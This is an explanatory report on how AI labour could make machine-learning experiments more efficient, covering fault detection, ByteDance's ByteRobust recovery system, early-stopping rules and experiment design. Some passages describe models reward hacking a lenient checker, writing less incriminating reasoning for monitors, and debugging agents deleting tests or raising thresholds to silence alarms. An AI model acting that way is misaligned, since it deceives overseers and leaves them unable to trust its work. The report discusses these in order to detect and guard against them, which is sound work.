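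In reinforcement learning, a rising reward can be a sign of a fault. Suppose a program marks a maths answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the last line. The model may learn to fill that line with numbers, so its reward rises while its maths gets no better. The loss and gradient norm can look normal throughout. Researchers can catch this by regularly testing the model on fresh tasks with a different scoring method. If the reward has risen from 40% to 70% but the score on fresh tasks has stayed at 42%, someone should pause the run and find out why.

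Another way to catch faults is to read the model's attempts, and AI labour has a large advantage over people at this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, so Astra could read 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each for $100. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar check already used in one of the company's own tests. An AI judge looks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives any attempt that cheated a score of zero.

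Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning than its predecessor did, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Monitors should therefore also check what the model did, for instance by inspecting the files it changed.

### Automated recovery at ByteDance

Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, the system ByteDance uses to automate much of this work. It kept a run on 9,600 chips productive for up to 97% of the time. ByteRobust inspects network equipment every 30 seconds, chips every 10 seconds and each machine's operating system every two seconds. Without these inspections, a lost chip would go unnoticed until a timeout after about ten minutes.

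If one machine is clearly broken, ByteRobust replaces it with a pre-tested spare and restarts training from a checkpoint. If the cause is unclear, it runs diagnostic tests, and if the machines pass, it retries training. If training still fails, it undoes recent code changes. As a last resort, it replays a reduced version of the job on small groups of machines to look for one that corrupts data.

ByteRobust's search for a faulty machine needs only two rounds. In an example with 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, it first divides them into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then rearranges them into groups of machines six numbers apart, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the only one in both failing groups, so ByteRobust removes it. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which was usually true at ByteDance.

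Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 chips each, only 1.2% of failures required the two-round search. Removing a machine straight away resolved 32.5%, trying again resolved 22.7%, and undoing code changes resolved 9.2%. Hard cases still took ByteRobust much longer, with training resuming after 71 minutes on average when a value became "not a number", compared with about a minute and a half for the most common chip errors.

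ByteRobust also makes deliberate restarts faster. On 16,384 chips, restarting with new code took 65 seconds, while resubmitting the whole job took 768. That saves about 3,200 chip-hours each time, and ByteDance's researchers restart often. Changes to code or data accounted for 17% of the interruptions and failures that the company recorded over three months.

The system accepts some false alarms. It may remove a group of eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because that is quicker than identifying the faulty ones. Checking can also cause new problems. In one case, a diagnostic tool accidentally cancelled a setting that controlled the chips' speed, which slowed the run.

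ByteRobust shows how much a lab can automate if engineers write some 40,000 lines of code, but it mostly follows fixed rules, so it isn't evidence about AI labour. Companies will put that much engineering into their biggest runs. AI labour could extend similar care to small experiments that nobody watches, and could take over work that people still do with ByteRobust, such as finding the bug in code that the system has just removed.

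### How good AI models are at finding faults

The best public evidence comes from OpenAI, which used to test its models on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of questions about real bottlenecks in its own research and engineering. OpenAI dropped the test in 2026 after a review found that some problems were impossible to solve under test conditions, so older scores may understate what the models could do.

OpenAI now tests its models on 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI regards debugging as a possible early sign of wider research ability, because it often means searching through large amounts of information but doesn't require building anything new. The score was below the level that OpenAI associates with "High" self-improvement capability in its safety framework. In November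 2026, OpenAI gave the newer GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating draws on more than one test, so it isn't a measure of how many of the bugs the newer model can fix.

The 78% score could be too low or too high as a guide to everyday work. These bugs were harder than most, since an ordinary bug doesn't take an expert days to fix. But people had already found all of them, so the set can't include silent bugs that nobody noticed, which may do the most harm. It is also easier to find a bug when told that one exists than to decide whether a normal-looking experiment contains one. Six of OpenAI's tasks are closer to the harder case, because the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments from real experiments without any hint of what to look for.

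False alarms matter here too, because they add to the warnings researchers have to read. Suppose a lab plans 100 experiments, of which 20 contain a bug. An AI reviewer finds 78% of the bugs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound experiments, so it produces about 24 warnings, of which about 16 are correct. If researchers fix those 16 experiments before launch, the valid share rises from 80% to about 96%, which multiplies information yield by 1.2. There is no gain if they are too busy to read the warnings.

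OpenAI also uses its models to debug live projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* reports that the team used early versions of that coding model to debug its training and diagnose test results. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). That run used more than 100,000 chips, so catching one fault a few hours earlier could have saved hundreds of thousands of dollars. Neither source gives a figure for the time or compute saved, but OpenAI evidently trusts its models with some of this work on its most expensive runs.

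AI models may also introduce bugs of their own, so AI labour increases the share of valid experiments only if it removes more bugs than it adds. Suppose that letting AI write the experiments raises the share with a bug from 20% to 30%. Checks would then have to catch a third of the bugs just to get back to 20%, and two-thirds to reach 10%.

A debugging agent can also silence an alarm without fixing the fault, for instance by deleting a test or raising a threshold. This is a realistic worry, because OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier 2026 model, that the model sometimes cheats (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). A lab can make this harder by keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them. It can also require a short script that fails before the fix and passes afterwards, which a person can read in a few minutes.

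### Whether the checking pays for itself

A review that raises the share of valid runs from 80% to 90% has to cost less than the earlier limit of 12.5% of the run's cost, or just under 40 cents for a $3 run. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so 40 cents would let it read 20,000 tokens and write 4,000, which is enough for a quick look at a short program.

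But a lab can review small runs together. The 30 runs in the optimiser test share code and cost $80 in total, so the limit for reviewing them all is $10. That pays for 500,000 tokens of input and 100,000 of output, enough to read the new code and much of the framework, write some tests and examine the results. For the $450,000 near-frontier run, the limit is over $56,000, which would pay for every check in this section several times over.

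Monitoring costs money for as long as the run lasts. The technology newsletter Latent Space estimated that GPT-6 could monitor a set of training runs for two days for about $100, while a junior engineer would cost $200 to $1,000 a day. At $50 a day, an AI monitor adds less than 0.01% to the cost of a run on 16,384 chips. It adds 13% to the cost of an experiment on eight chips, which is $384 a day, and costs more than the experiment itself if there is only one chip.

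Small experiments therefore need cheaper monitoring. Simple rules can check the loss, gradient norm and speed of every run for almost nothing, and call an AI model only when something looks wrong. If that happens in one in ten single-chip runs, and each investigation costs $2, monitoring adds an average of 20 cents per run. The rules would still miss bugs that leave those numbers looking normal, so for small experiments the review before launch matters more.

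## When can a sound run be stopped early, and what does that save?

A run with no faults can still waste compute. If the new optimiser is well behind the old one a third of the way through a $2,400 run, spending the remaining $1,600 may only confirm what the researcher already believes. Stopping saves that money, but the lab may abandon an optimiser that would have overtaken the old one by the end of the run.

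### When the rest of a run is worth its cost

A researcher should continue a run only while the expected value of what the lab would learn from the rest of it exceeds the value of using the same compute elsewhere. Suppose the new optimiser would save the lab $10 million if it proved better, and there is a chance p that the lab would discover this by finishing the run. Continuing is then worth an expected p × $10 million. If the lab could rent unlimited chips, it should spend the $1,600 needed to finish the run whenever p is above 0.016%. But chips are scarce, and the lab could use them to test something else. If the lab finds one improvement of this size per $1 million of experiments, $1,600 of compute is worth $16,000 elsewhere, so p has to be above 0.16%.

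Most runs have much less at stake. Many belong to a sweep, a set of runs that differ in only a few settings, such as the learning rate. If choosing the second-best learning rate would cost the lab $50,000, the same calculation gives a threshold of 32%. A lab can therefore stop runs in a sweep on weak evidence, but it should be almost certain before giving up on a promising idea.

*Bayes Optimal Early Stopping Policies for Black-Box Optimization* (2019) defines a stopping rule as a function that takes the measurements so far and returns "stop" or "continue". One example is to stop if accuracy has not improved in the last ten steps. The paper also considers policies that suspend runs and resume them later. Suspending a run is safer than stopping it for good, since the lab can return to the checkpoint if the other candidates perform poorly, and keeping the checkpoint takes only some storage.

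### Rules that compare runs with each other

Nobody knows p exactly, so tuning software uses simpler rules. *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017) describes the median stopping rule in Google's internal tuning service. At each step, the software averages each completed run's results up to that step, and it stops a new run if its best result so far is below the median of those averages. For example, if three completed runs averaged 40%, 50% and 60% accuracy over their first 1,000 steps, the rule stops a new run that has not reached 50% by then. The rule is fairly lenient because it compares the new run's best result with averages that include the other runs' weak early results.

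In Google's tests, the rule made tuning two to three times faster than random search, which picks settings at random and trains every run to the end. It still found the best run each time. When Golovin and colleagues replayed completed searches in shuffled order, the rule almost never stopped the run that had performed best. Amazon's tuning service uses a similar rule, and *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* (2020) reports that it did at least as well as forecasts from two kinds of statistical model.

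Successive halving is more aggressive. The software trains all the candidates briefly, ranks them, drops the worse half, and doubles the total training of the rest. It repeats this until one candidate remains. The steps below are for 64 candidates, where a full run takes 64 units of compute.

| Candidates still training | Total training each has received | Compute added at this step |
|---|---|---|
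| 64 | 1 unit | 64 |
| 32 | 2 units | 32 |
| 16 | 4 units | 32 |
| 8 | 8 units | 32 |
| 4 | 16 units | 32 |
| 2 | 32 units | 32 |
| 1 | 64 units | 32 |

Halving takes 256 units in total, while training all 64 candidates to the end would take 64 × 64 = 4,096, or 16 times as much. At $2,400 for a full run, the search costs $9,600 instead of about $154,000. These figures assume that the software resumes each survivor from a checkpoint. If it restarts the survivors from scratch at every step, each step takes 64 units, the total rises to 448, and the saving falls to a factor of about nine.

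The saving is only worthwhile if early rankings are reliable. The best candidate has to survive six cuts, the first after less than 2% of its training. It wins 94% of the time if it has a 99% chance of surviving each cut, but only 74% if that chance is 95%.

A lab can reduce this risk by making the first cut later. If every candidate trains for 8 units before the first cut, and the number of candidates then halves as before, eight candidates reach the end and the total is 1,280 units, a 3.2-fold saving. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) uses a rule that drops half of the remaining runs at equal intervals. With 64 candidates and seven intervals, each candidate completes a seventh of its training before the first cut, and the saving is about 3.5-fold.

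How early the first cut should come depends on how quickly good candidates pull ahead, which researchers often don't know in advance. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) therefore divides the budget among several versions of successive halving. In the paper's example, a full run is 81 units and each cut keeps a third of the candidates. The most aggressive version starts 81 candidates with 1 unit each, the next starts 27 with 3 units each, and so on. The last trains five candidates to the end. Each version uses about the same compute, so the lab never relies entirely on early rankings.

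Hyperband was over 20 times faster than random search at tuning image classifiers on three datasets. It cycles through versions of early stopping that range from aggressive to cautious, in case early results are misleading. On two of the datasets, repeating only the most aggressive version worked much better than Hyperband, because early results there predicted final results well. In another test, on handwritten digits, a less aggressive version did best and Hyperband nearly matched it.

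Both methods can leave chips idle on a large cluster, because the software cannot rank the candidates until all of them have finished a step. If 63 have finished and one is still running on a slow machine, the 63 must wait. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) solved this in *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* with an asynchronous version, ASHA. Whenever a chip becomes free, ASHA looks for a candidate in the top group of those that have finished the same step so far, and trains it further. If there is none, ASHA starts a new candidate.

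ASHA therefore sometimes promotes a candidate that later results would have ruled out. At the first step, the number of such mistakes is roughly the square root of the number of candidates, or about 8 out of 64 but only 100 out of 10,000. In a test with 500 machines, ASHA found good settings for a language model about three times as fast as Google's Vizier. The comparison slightly favours ASHA because Vizier ran without its early-stopping rule, which had a bug at the time.

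### Predicting the rest of the curve

Ranking runs by their current results ignores how fast they are improving. A run that is behind but improving quickly may be a better use of compute than one that is ahead but has levelled off. Learning-curve extrapolation fits a formula to a run's learning curve so far and uses it to predict the rest.

Suppose a run's loss is 4.0 after 1,000 steps, 3.5 after 2,000 and 3.25 after 4,000. Each doubling of the steps brings half as much improvement as the previous one, which fits the formula 3 + 1,000/steps. The formula predicts a loss of 3.06 after 16,000 steps and never less than 3. If another run has already finished at 2.9, this one looks unable to beat it.

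Many formulas can fit three points, so early Bayesian models considered a family of curves and gave more weight to those that fitted better. They forecast a range of outcomes with probabilities, and the software stops a run if it has little chance of beating the best result so far. Golovin and colleagues cite earlier work in which stopping runs this way reduced compute by 40–60% on three tuning tasks. Their own version, which compares the shape of a curve with those of past runs, used about 50% fewer processor-hours and found settings of similar quality.

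Early Bayesian models were slow because they had to sample many possible curves for each forecast. Adriaensen (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, presents LC-PFN, a neural network that is trained in advance on artificial learning curves and then produces each forecast in a single pass. It gave competitive forecasts on 20,000 real curves from many kinds of model.

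Newer work uses small models to predict the shape of a large model's loss curve. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each run's loss by its final loss and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed. The curves were nearly identical for models between about 100 million and 3.9 billion parameters. This happens only if the runs have the same number of training tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule and the same optimiser timescale, which is roughly the share of the run over which the model averages its past updates.

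To use this for early stopping, a lab trains a small model to the end and then starts the large one. Suppose the small model's loss 30% of the way through training was 1.2 times its final loss. If the large model's loss at the same point is 2.64, its final loss should be about 2.64 ÷ 1.2 = 2.2. Bergsma and colleagues match a whole stretch of the curve instead of one point, which makes the estimate less sensitive to noise.

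They tested the method on sweeps of one setting, weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training. It picked a nearly optimal value after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion. Choosing whichever run was ahead at that point failed for the smaller model. In a sweep of ten values, stopping every run at 30% and then finishing only the winner uses as much compute as 3.7 full runs instead of ten.

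The shared curve also helps researchers halt broken runs. In one run of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, a numerical bug raised the loss, but the increase was visible in the ordinary curve only after 90% of training. Comparison with a smaller model's curve showed that the problem had started near 60%, when the job restarted on a different set of chips.

This method suits tuning better than testing new ideas. A new optimiser may change the shape of the curve, in which case the small reference run would have to use it too. The lab would also be assuming that the optimiser affects small and large models in the same way, which may be what the experiment is meant to find out.

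### Why repeated checking misleads

Besides missing good ideas by stopping runs that are behind, a lab can adopt bad ones by stopping because a candidate is ahead. Suppose a researcher compares two equally good optimisers on many pairs of runs with different random seeds. A standard statistical test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference if the researcher applies it once, at the end. If they apply it at five equally spaced points and stop the first time it finds a difference, the chance is about 14%, and with ten checks it is about 19%.

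Statisticians know this problem from A/B tests, which compare two versions of a web page by showing each to randomly chosen visitors. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the false-positive rate approaches 100% if checking continues indefinitely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey in which nothing had any effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The standard test's false-positive rate rose far above 5%, while a corrected test's rate stayed below 5%.

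One type of correction uses a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the new optimiser wins 80% of pairs or 50%. Each win multiplies the score by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each loss multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the optimisers are equally good, the expected score stays at 1, because half of 1.6 plus half of 0.4 is 1. In that case the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the researcher can check it after every pair and stop if it reaches 20.

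Allowing the experiment to stop at any time requires a stricter test. The score passes 20 only after seven straight wins, whereas five would be enough in a standard test of exactly five pairs. But the researcher can stop early if the difference is large, or add more pairs if the result is unclear, without invalidating the test. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed such methods for A/B tests, and *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that Adobe offers its customers. *Using Sequential Statistical Tests for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2021) explored whether the same idea could save compute in machine learning.

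Checking one pair of learning curves many times doesn't replace doing several runs. All the points on a curve share the same random seed, so a lucky run can stay lucky throughout. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.006 in the final losses of runs that differed only in their seed. With this much noise, the luckiest of 64 equally good candidates would finish about 0.014 below the average loss. A lab that stops the other 63 should therefore repeat the winner with new seeds before it believes the improvement.

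### How early stopping goes wrong

Early rankings are least reliable when learning curves cross. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers and found that their ranking often changed during training, so a lab that stopped its optimiser test after the first third could easily choose the wrong one. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) also found that crossing curves make successive halving less reliable, although its curves show how models improve with more data, not with longer training.

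Some curves cross because of how researchers set up the sweep. When Bergsma and colleagues varied the batch size but kept weight decay fixed, the optimiser's timescale changed too, and the curves crossed. When they adjusted weight decay to keep the timescale constant, the curves stayed in the same order throughout, and the team could identify the best batch size after 25% of training.

The learning-rate schedule can also hide a gain until late in the run. A high learning rate makes the model's parameters jump around, which keeps the loss up. When the rate falls during the cooldown near the end, the parameters settle and the loss drops quickly. A run that keeps its learning rate high for longer can therefore look worse for most of its length and still finish ahead. Zhao and colleagues trained runs with two lengths of cooldown, both starting after the first 20% of training. The run that was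 ahead at the 20% mark finished ahead in only 45% of pairs, no better than chance. To get a fairer comparison, researchers can take a checkpoint from each run, lower the learning rate over a short side run, and compare the results.

Abilities that appear late cause a similar problem. Suppose a model must get five steps right to complete a task. If it succeeds at each step 60% of the time, it completes the task about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). At 90% per step, it completes the task about 59% of the time. A researcher who watches only the task score may see almost no progress for much of the run and stop it, even though the model is improving steadily. Scoring each step separately would show the improvement, but someone has to write that test before the run starts.

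Software can guard against some of these failures. *Amazon SageMaker Automatic Model Tuning* notes that a setting that looks poor at first can end up the best. Amazon's service therefore waits for a minimum number of training steps before stopping any run, and bases that number on the length of completed runs. This helps with runs that start slowly, but not with those that improve only in the last tenth of training.

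A stopped run also leaves an unclear negative result. The record shows only that the optimiser was behind at 20% of training with a particular learning rate, but a colleague who reads it a year later may conclude that the optimiser doesn't work and never try it again. The lab also can't tell how often it stops runs that would have won unless it finishes some rejected runs, chosen at random. In the 64-candidate example, finishing one run rejected at the first cut adds 63 units and reduces the saving from 16-fold to about 13-fold. Measuring the error rate is worth that much extra compute, although the lab would need to do this in many sweeps to get a good estimate.

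### What AI labour could add

Researchers interviewed by Forethought listed early stopping and constant monitoring among the ways AI labour could improve experiments. Software already stops runs, so the gain from AI has to come from judgement that simple rules lack. A median rule compares a single number with those from other runs, while an AI model can also read the code, the configuration, the other measurements and the reason for the experiment.

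*LLMZero* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested early stopping on reinforcement-learning runs at Amazon. Every 15 minutes, a language model compared plots of the current run with those of the best completed run and judged whether the current run was still likely to beat it. It stopped 62.1% of runs early, which saved an estimated 40–60% of chip time. The whole system's language-model calls cost $48 across four tasks, very little compared with the cost of the thousands of chip-hours each task used.

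The system sometimes continued after a bad result. In its best strategy for a set of chemistry problems, the validation score fell from 33.2% to 32.8% in the fourth of five phases, then rose to 35.6% in the fifth. However, the estimate of chip time saved compares the system with one that never stops anything, and a median stopping rule might have saved much of the same compute.

Zhao and colleagues compared language models with curve-fitting software. They collected 682 real training runs and had each forecaster predict the rest of each run from its first 20%. The language models also saw the configuration, a description and parts of the code. A skill score of 0 means the forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it was perfect.

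| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

AI labour adds little to forecasting smooth pretraining curves, because cheaper software does nearly as well. It helps more with noisy curves, but those forecasts are still poor. The low scores on public runs came mostly from sparse records, which a well-organised lab can avoid.

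Better forecasts do not always lead to better decisions. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten pretraining sweeps with 85 runs in total, and in each sweep continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol expected to finish best. On average, the chosen run fell short of the best by less than 1% of the gap between the best and worst runs in the sweep. This took about two-thirds less compute than finishing every run. It also took 34–43% less compute than continuing whichever runs were ahead, which matched that result only when a quarter or half of each sweep was finished. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, using the model's forecasts was no better than keeping the current leaders.

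The clearest advantage came from knowing about changes that had not yet taken effect. Some runs froze part of the model after step 150, beyond the steps the forecasters saw. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs, while choosing the current leader was right in 46%. This was a fairly easy case, because freezing part of a model this early is likely to make it worse. With the two cooldown lengths, where the answer is less obvious, Claude Opus 5 was right in 73% of pairs.

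Letting the models run code and search the literature raised their skill by only 0.11 at most, and each forecast cost up to 18 times as much. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three related runs, however, reduced its error on loss curves by 39%. If this holds inside labs, a good archive of past experiments would be more useful than assigning many more AI researchers to the same curve. AI labour could still help to build that archive by recording each run's code, settings and reason for stopping.

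AI labour could also fit the stopping rule to the question. Before launching the optimiser test, an AI model could work out how large a gap would change the lab's decision, estimate the seed noise from past runs, and choose when to check. It might rule out stopping before the cooldown, or schedule short side runs to test for late gains. A person can do this too, but it might take an hour, which is hard to justify for an $80 experiment.

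A tailored rule matters most for runs outside any sweep. A near-frontier experiment may have only one competing run, so there is no median to compare it with. A wrong decision could also cost millions. The lab has to combine forecasts from smaller models with an understanding of what the change should do. None of these tests measured how well AI models make such decisions.

### Savings that labs may already have

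Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes stopping experiments early among the reasons why abundant labour might speed up AI research more than it would speed up a factory. But labs don't have to wait for AI researchers to get much of this saving, including a 16-fold saving on a sweep, because existing tuning software can already stop runs early. Google was using Vizier across the company by 2017, and the popular tuning packages Ray Tune and Optuna have long included ASHA. *Open Source Vizier* (2022) offers the median rule and curve prediction as standard options.

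Sweeps are also only part of a lab's work. If they used 30% of experiment compute and all ran to the end, a 16-fold saving on sweeps would reduce total experiment compute to 0.7 + 0.3/16 = 0.72 of its original level, multiplying information yield by about 1.4. A lab that already stops its sweeps early has already made this gain.

The remaining gain would have to come mainly from one-off comparisons. Suppose these take 90% of the compute in a lab that already tunes efficiently, and AI labour could safely stop half of them halfway through. The lab would save 22.5% of its compute, and its yield would rise by a factor of 1.29. This estimate assumes that people currently let all these runs finish. The large share of cancelled jobs in cluster logs suggests that people already stop many of them by hand, and on those runs AI labour would save only the time between when a run stops being useful and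 when someone notices.

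## How can an experiment be designed to tell more per unit of compute?

If everyone can already guess the result of an experiment, running it wastes compute even if someone stops it halfway. A lab learns more from the same chips when it tests things it is unsure about and measures the results with less noise.

### Choosing a question

Expected information gain is the average amount by which an experiment will reduce uncertainty, calculated before anyone has seen the result:

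expected information gain = H(now) − average of H(after), weighted by the chance of each result

H is the uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no question where the answer is yes with probability p, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is 50% and 0.29 bits when p is 95%. An experiment that always gives the right answer removes all of this uncertainty.

Noise widens the relative difference between what an uncertain researcher and a confident one learn from a test. Suppose a small test of the new optimiser gives the right answer 90% of the time. A researcher who starts out 50% confident in the optimiser gains 0.53 bits of information, but one who starts out 95% confident gains only 0.12 bits on average. The confident researcher has an 86% chance of seeing a good result, which would raise their confidence to 99%. A bad result would lower it only to 68%, because they would have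 reason to suspect the test was wrong.

If that researcher would adopt the optimiser whatever the test shows, the 0.12 bits have no value. The value of an experiment is the expected benefit of the best decision after seeing the result, minus the expected benefit of the best decision without it.

One experiment can yield fewer bits of information than another and still be worth more. Suppose a change is equally likely to save the lab $1,000 or cost it $1,000. Adopting it without a test is worth nothing on average, but a perfect test would let the lab adopt it only if it helps, which is worth 50% × $1,000 = $500. Now suppose another change has a 5% chance of saving $10 million and a 95% chance of costing $1 million. Without a test, the lab should reject it. With a perfect test, the lab gains 5% × $10 million = $500,000 on average. Testing the second change yields less than a third as many bits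 as testing the first but is worth a thousand times as much.

Bits are still a useful guide when nobody can put a value on the decision, for example in a study of why a method works. Such an experiment can yield more than one bit, since finding out which of eight equally likely explanations is right yields three bits.

A researcher can check whether a planned run is worth doing by writing down the result they expect and what they would do after each possible result. If they would do the same thing in every case, they can skip the run. Few people do this for an $80 experiment, but an AI model could do it for every job in the queue.

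### How many runs a comparison needs

Seed noise determines how many runs it takes to compare the two optimisers. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss between runs that differ only in their seed, and δ the true gap in loss between the two optimisers. With n runs of each, the difference between their average losses has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a gap that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. For this, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. Solving for n gives:

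runs per optimiser ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

Detecting a gap between two optimisers takes about 16 runs of each if the gap is as large as the seed noise. A gap half that size takes four times as many runs.

Researchers can often reduce this number by pairing runs. The two runs in a pair start from the same random parameters and read the data in the same order, so they differ only in the optimiser. An unlucky start then hurts both, and much of its effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. If the results within pairs have correlation ρ, the number of pairs needed is the figure from the formula multiplied by 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.8, 15.7 becomes 3.1, so four pairs are enough.

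The table shows what this means for the $2,400 runs in the optimiser example.

| True gap | Runs with separate seeds | Cost | Runs in pairs (correlation 0.8) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the seed noise | 32 | $77,000 | 8 | $19,000 |
| Half the seed noise | 126 | $302,000 | 26 | $62,000 |
| A quarter of the seed noise | 502 | $1.2 million | 102 | $245,000 |

These figures assume that the researcher knows the size of the noise from past runs. If they have to estimate it from the same experiment, they need about six pairs instead of four. Pairing also helps less if the two runs soon become different from each other. A new optimiser changes every step of training, so the same starting point may lead to quite different models, and the correlation could be well below 0.8. The correlation is likely to be higher for a small change, such as a slightly different learning rate.

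A lab often needs fewer runs if it only has to choose between two options. If the true gap between two optimisers equals the standard deviation of the seed noise, the better one scores higher in a single comparison with separate seeds 76% of the time. If the two runs share a seed and their results have a correlation of 0.8, this rises to 94%, which would take five runs of each optimiser with separate seeds. A 6% risk of choosing the wrong option is fine for a minor setting but probably too high for the optimiser of a flagship model.

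AI models don't always account for noise. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had human experts and AI models direct experiments on the same machine-learning tasks. In the transcripts they reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models they tested, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. A lab could correct this by having its software repeat experiments automatically with different seeds.

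### Testing several changes in the same runs

Researchers usually test one change at a time because the result is easy to interpret. With three changes to test, a factorial design, which tries every combination, can estimate each change's average effect just as precisely in half as many runs.

| Run | New optimiser | New learning-rate schedule | New data mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
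| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the eight runs use the new optimiser and four use the old one. The new schedule and the new data are equally common in both groups, so their effects cancel out. The difference between the two groups' average results therefore estimates the optimiser's effect. The researcher then regroups the same eight runs to estimate the effects of the schedule and the data with the same precision.

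Testing one change at a time with that precision takes 16 runs, four of the unchanged system and four for each of the three changes. The factorial design saves compute because every run contributes to all three estimates. With seven changes, eight well-chosen combinations can replace the 32 runs needed to test them one at a time. This works only if no change alters the effect of another.

The full design for three changes can also show whether they interact. If the new optimiser works well only with the new schedule, runs 4 and 8 will look unusually good. Someone who tested each change separately would never have tried the two together and might have dropped both.

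Interactions also make the averages harder to interpret. If the optimiser improves results with the old schedule and worsens them by the same amount with the new one, its average effect is zero. The researcher then has to compare the combinations directly, with only two runs of each. A silent bug in any of the eight runs distorts all three estimates. Someone also has to make the three changes work together in code and perhaps retune the learning rate for each combination. This extra work is one reason to test changes separately, but it would matter less if AI labour were cheap.

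### Measures with less noise

The number of runs needed scales with σ²/δ², so a measure that doubles the gap relative to the noise cuts that number to a quarter. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this ratio of gap to noise varies between language-model benchmarks. It defines a benchmark's signal as the largest difference in score between any two models in a group, divided by the average score. It defines noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, again divided by the average.

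Heineman and colleagues estimated a benchmark's noise from how much its score varied between checkpoints of a single run, because this required no extra training. To check this method, they trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, half with different starting values and half with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between these models. A lab can therefore use a single run to get a rough idea of which benchmarks are noisy.

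Heineman and colleagues then tested whether a benchmark's ratio of signal to noise predicts good decisions, using existing models from an earlier project. For each of 25 training datasets, there were several small models and one with a billion parameters. For each benchmark, they counted how often the small models ranked two datasets in the same order as the billion-parameter models. The ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings agreed. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

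The most effective improvement was to score the benchmark in bits per byte instead of giving the usual one point per correct answer. Suppose a change raises the probability that a small model gives to the correct answer from 0.1% to 1%. The model will still almost always get it wrong, so its score under the usual method stays near zero. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text, divided by the text's length in bytes. In this example, the value before dividing by length falls from 10.0 bits to 6.6, so the researcher sees the improvement.

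The table shows the effect on five benchmarks, with small models of 150 million parameters.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct order, usual score | Correct order, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH (maths) | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
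| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

On the two maths benchmarks, choosing a dataset by the usual score of a small model was about as good as tossing a coin. A lab that did so would have wasted the experiment, however many bugs it had removed first. Bits per byte, which measures how much probability a model gives to the right answer, led to better decisions on 90% of all benchmarks. But a model can give the right answer more probability and still not produce it, so a lab also needs the usual score once its models are good enough to get some answers right.

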